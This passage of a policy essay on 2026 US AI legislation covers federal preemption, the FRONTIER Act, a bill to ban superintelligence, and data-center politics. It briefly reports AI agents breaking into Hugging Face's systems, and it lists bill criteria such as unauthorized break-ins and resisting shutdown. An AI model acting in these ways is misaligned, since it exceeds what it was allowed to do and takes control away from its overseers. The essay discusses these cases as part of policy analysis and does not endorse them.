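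But the safety side was divided. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the editor, Shakeel Hashim, called the draft the most serious AI safety bill yet. He liked that auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it followed its own plan. The draft gave the auditors no power to make a company obey, but one of Trahan's aides told him that the final bill would. If so, Hashim thought, the bill would give many safety advocates what they most wanted. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that the bill would start building the federal machinery that AI needs, and that waiting for a better Congress would lose time.

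The 130 groups couldn't accept this trade. It may be worthwhile to someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible within a few years and wants audits to start now, but anyone who doubts that would be giving up laws that already protect people in exchange for inspections of a danger they don't believe in. Urgency can also be a reason to reject the trade. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the technology moves that quickly, states may need their powers most during the years when they would lose them.

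### From a ceiling to a floor

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The sponsors then split it into separate bills, and in July the House Science Committee approved eleven that contained most of the draft. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its preemption clause was narrower than the draft's. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but did not preempt state rules for businesses that use AI, protections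 for minors or generally applicable law. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrollable AI, called the bill a "positive step", according to the L.A. Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

On 3 November Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Sixteen days later Trahan published an outline that changed the clause to "floor preemption", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. A federal floor, like the federal minimum wage, applies everywhere but lets states set stricter rules. If the federal law required an annual audit and a state required one every six months, the state's rule would stand. The June letter had asked for this, but it probably had little to do with the change, because the election had just removed most of Trahan's reason to compromise.

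Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November, and its wording matters. Two audit schedules are easy to compare, but it is harder to decide whether a state law that demands fewer audits and larger fines is "more protective" than the federal one. If a judge has to decide, companies can still litigate for years.

### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until the government has set up an agency to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep running when a person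 tries to shut the system down.

This definition avoids the vagueness that Emily Bender criticizes in the term "artificial intelligence", because a tester can check whether a program breaks into servers. But if meeting one criterion is enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July would probably already qualify, and the bill would ban much of what OpenAI and Anthropic now build. If a system must meet every criterion, a company could avoid the ban by making sure its model failed one.

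AI Now's program starts with companies and present uses of AI. In 2023 it published a "zero trust" framework with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the campaign group Accountable Tech. The three groups said governments should enforce existing laws, set clear rules that are easy to administer, and make companies prove at every stage that a system isn't harmful. The rules included bans on uses such as emotion recognition and social scoring, and limits on the power of the dominant cloud companies. AI Now's 2025 report kept this agenda and added support for workers who organize against harmful uses of AI.

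The two programs would overlap more than their language suggests. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right that "general" safety is intractable to assess, a company that had to prove its next general-purpose model harmless would fail and could not release it. Taken literally, AI Now's burden of proof could block a frontier model as firmly as Sanders's pause, without relying on claims about extinction. The main difference is that the burden of proof would also cover small software that scores tenants, which the pause would not.

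Critics of extinction talk have disputed Sanders's reasons for his bill more than its text, as Bender and Hanna did on their podcast. Gebru and Émile Torres have a reason to support the bill, since they want researchers to stop trying to build artificial general intelligence, but a critic could say that legislators endorse the industry's story about itself by naming a law after superintelligence. It isn't clear whether AI Now or DAIR would support the bill.

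Other politicians on the left have built on the proposal. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan in November, also wants to ban recursive self-improvement and set up an independent safety agency. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who co-sponsored Sanders's bill, plans one that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. It would also impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorized systems.

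### Data centers

AI Now has put much of its recent effort into data centers, an issue on which many people share its distrust of the companies. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers in November, and in one exit poll 56% said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring. Because the question combined the two subjects, the answers could reflect worry about electricity bills, lost jobs or superintelligence.

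Ten days after the election, the AI Now Institute criticized the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a bill to speed up federal permits for energy projects and other construction. Its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry and said it preempted the few powers local, state and Tribal authorities had over Big Tech and sped up data-center building "in exchange for token ratepayer protections".

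The charge about local power is partly right. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says zoning, siting and permits for data centers remain state and local questions, so a county that has voted against a data center can still refuse one. But the bill weakens other ways to oppose projects. According to Popular Information's *Fossil fuels get guarantees. Renewables get promises*, opponents would have 150 days to sue under the main federal environmental law, and a court that found a violation could send the permit back to the agency but couldn't cancel it. State regulators who wanted to block a project to protect water would need "clear and convincing evidence" of harm, whereas developers previously had to show that their projects were safe.

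Whether the bill is "token" is harder to judge. It directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat who helped write it, expected data centers to pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). If all of the extra money went to lowering household bills, each American household would save about $26 a year. That saving is real but small, and it rests on a supporter's estimate.

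Public Citizen also opposed the bill, though it called the same ratepayer provisions "strong and sorely needed". It objected to the bill's weakening of environmental laws and expected a better deal once the new Congress met in January. The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, with 15 Democrats in favour, and Trump signed it on 3 December.

They have also lost to unions that want the construction jobs. By June, unions had helped defeat state restrictions in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania, Transformer reports. The AFL-CIO opposes preemption alongside AI Now, but that doesn't commit its member unions to a moratorium.

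Someone who fears extinction might support a moratorium on data centers for a different reason, since developers need them to train larger models. In New York, Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act on frontier safety and co-sponsored a bill, which the legislature passed, for a one-year moratorium on data centers. But a moratorium is a crude way to slow dangerous AI. It leaves existing data centers running, and companies can build new ones in another state or country. It would also block a new data center that only stored hospital records.

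### Why the critics turn to the states

These critics prefer state law, even though their distrust of AI companies is a reason to want a strong regulator and the federal government could be the strongest. This is partly because they also distrust the administration that would enforce a federal law.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC fought each of these moves and argued that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state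 laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Even a good federal statute would give power to the same officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license the auditors, and the secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A safety advocate would see that as the power to stop a dangerous model, which nobody in the US government clearly has now. But this administration gave Anthropic an ultimatum over its limits on military use, so a critic could reasonably worry that officials would use the emergency power against a company that refused a contract and leave a friendlier company alone. Public Citizen reasoned similarly about BAAJA, which it expected Trump not to implement as Congress wrote it.

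Some Republicans also want states to be able to regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and 17 Republican governors had opposed it, the ACLU notes. Byron Donalds, the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida, also disagreed with Trump about preempting state AI laws.

State law has weaknesses that the critics mention less often. Companies and the federal government can put pressure on a state, too. Colorado rewrote its AI Act in May after xAI and the Justice Department sued, and EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". A state also can't do much about a model that escapes control in a data center elsewhere. Fiefia would leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give the federal government catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division would suit people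 who think both kinds of harm are real. People who doubt the catastrophic risks may also find it acceptable as long as the states keep their powers, since it leaves the states the work they consider important and gives the federal government responsibility for risks they consider unlikely.

### Where each group stands

The table compares three groups on eight kinds of regulation. The first column of positions covers AI Now, DAIR and others who doubt the extinction warnings or think they get too much attention. Some signers of the June letter have no known view on extinction. The second column of positions covers Sanders, his allies and other politicians on the left who want to prevent AI catastrophes, though not all of them have said they expect extinction.

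In *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, recommended outside audits, national AI agencies, liability for harm and controls on access to computing power. The Center for AI Policy, another safety group, drafted a bill in 2024 that would have required permits for the most dangerous systems.

| Instrument | Critics who doubt extinction | Progressives who fear catastrophe | AI safety groups |
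|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of developers | Unknown | Khanna plans penalties for deploying unauthorized systems (Crowell & Moring) | The Center for AI Policy supported permits; others unknown |
| Thresholds on computing power | Unknown, though the June letter welcomed transparency rules for the largest developers (Demand Progress) | Unknown; the Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence by ability (Crowell & Moring) | Support for controls on computing power (Future of Life Institute) |
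| Government safety institutes | Support for federal standard-setting, without preemption (Demand Progress) | Support for a new agency: Sanders, Casar, El-Sayed (Crowell & Moring) | Support (Future of Life Institute) |
| Audits | Conditional support, but audits alone don't make a product safe (Demand Progress) | Representative-elect Scott Wiener supports them; Sanders unknown (Crowell & Moring) | Strong support from many (Transformer) |
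| Civil-rights and labor rules | Support (Demand Progress) | Unknown | The Alliance for Secure AI signed a letter defending state protections (Demand Progress); others unknown |
| Antitrust | Support for limits on dominant cloud companies (AI Now's 2023 framework) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Data-center limits | AI Now opposes easier building (AI Now Institute) | Representative-elect William Lawrence of Michigan opposes local projects (Crowell & Moring) | Unknown |
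| Ban on superintelligence | Unknown on the bill; Gebru and Torres want work on AGI to stop | Support: Sanders, Casar, Khanna, El-Sayed (Crowell & Moring) | Support from the Future of Life Institute; others unknown |

No cell in the table shows the critics opposing something the safety groups want. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because many cells are unknown and organizations often stay silent about policies their allies favor. But it is consistent with events in June, when the critics opposed a package but not the audits in it.

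### When the coalition holds

Critics of extinction talk and AI safety groups have worked together best when opposing company self-regulation and attempts by Congress to block state AI laws. Either policy would hurt both groups, so they can sign the same letter without agreeing on what AI might do. They can also both demand outside audits or incident reports, since the same audit can check a model for bias and for the risk of losing control of it.

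Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when their AI systems do something that would be unlawful for a person, without preempting state law, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors asked for something close to this in 2023, and safety advocates have wanted liability as well. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, so people who fear extinction also need rules that can stop a model before anyone trains or releases it. They will accept greater drawbacks from such rules than the critics would.

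The two sides could also disagree about antitrust. AI Now wants to weaken the dominant companies, while a coordinated slowdown might need an exemption from antitrust law. A critic who suspects that extinction warnings serve the industry would scrutinize that exemption.

The new Congress will test the coalition. Democrats plan to introduce many AI and data-center bills in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). House committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats can't pass much without Republicans.

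According to National Law Review, these obstacles favor bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act and make preemption much less likely. I'm less sure about preemption. Republicans who vote for audits will want something in return, and Obernolte asked for a limit on state laws twice in 2026. If they ask again, safety groups will have to decide, as they did in June, whether audits are worth that limit. The critics have already faced a similar bargain in BAAJA, which paired new charges on data centers with weaker environmental review, and AI Now and Public Citizen both rejected it.
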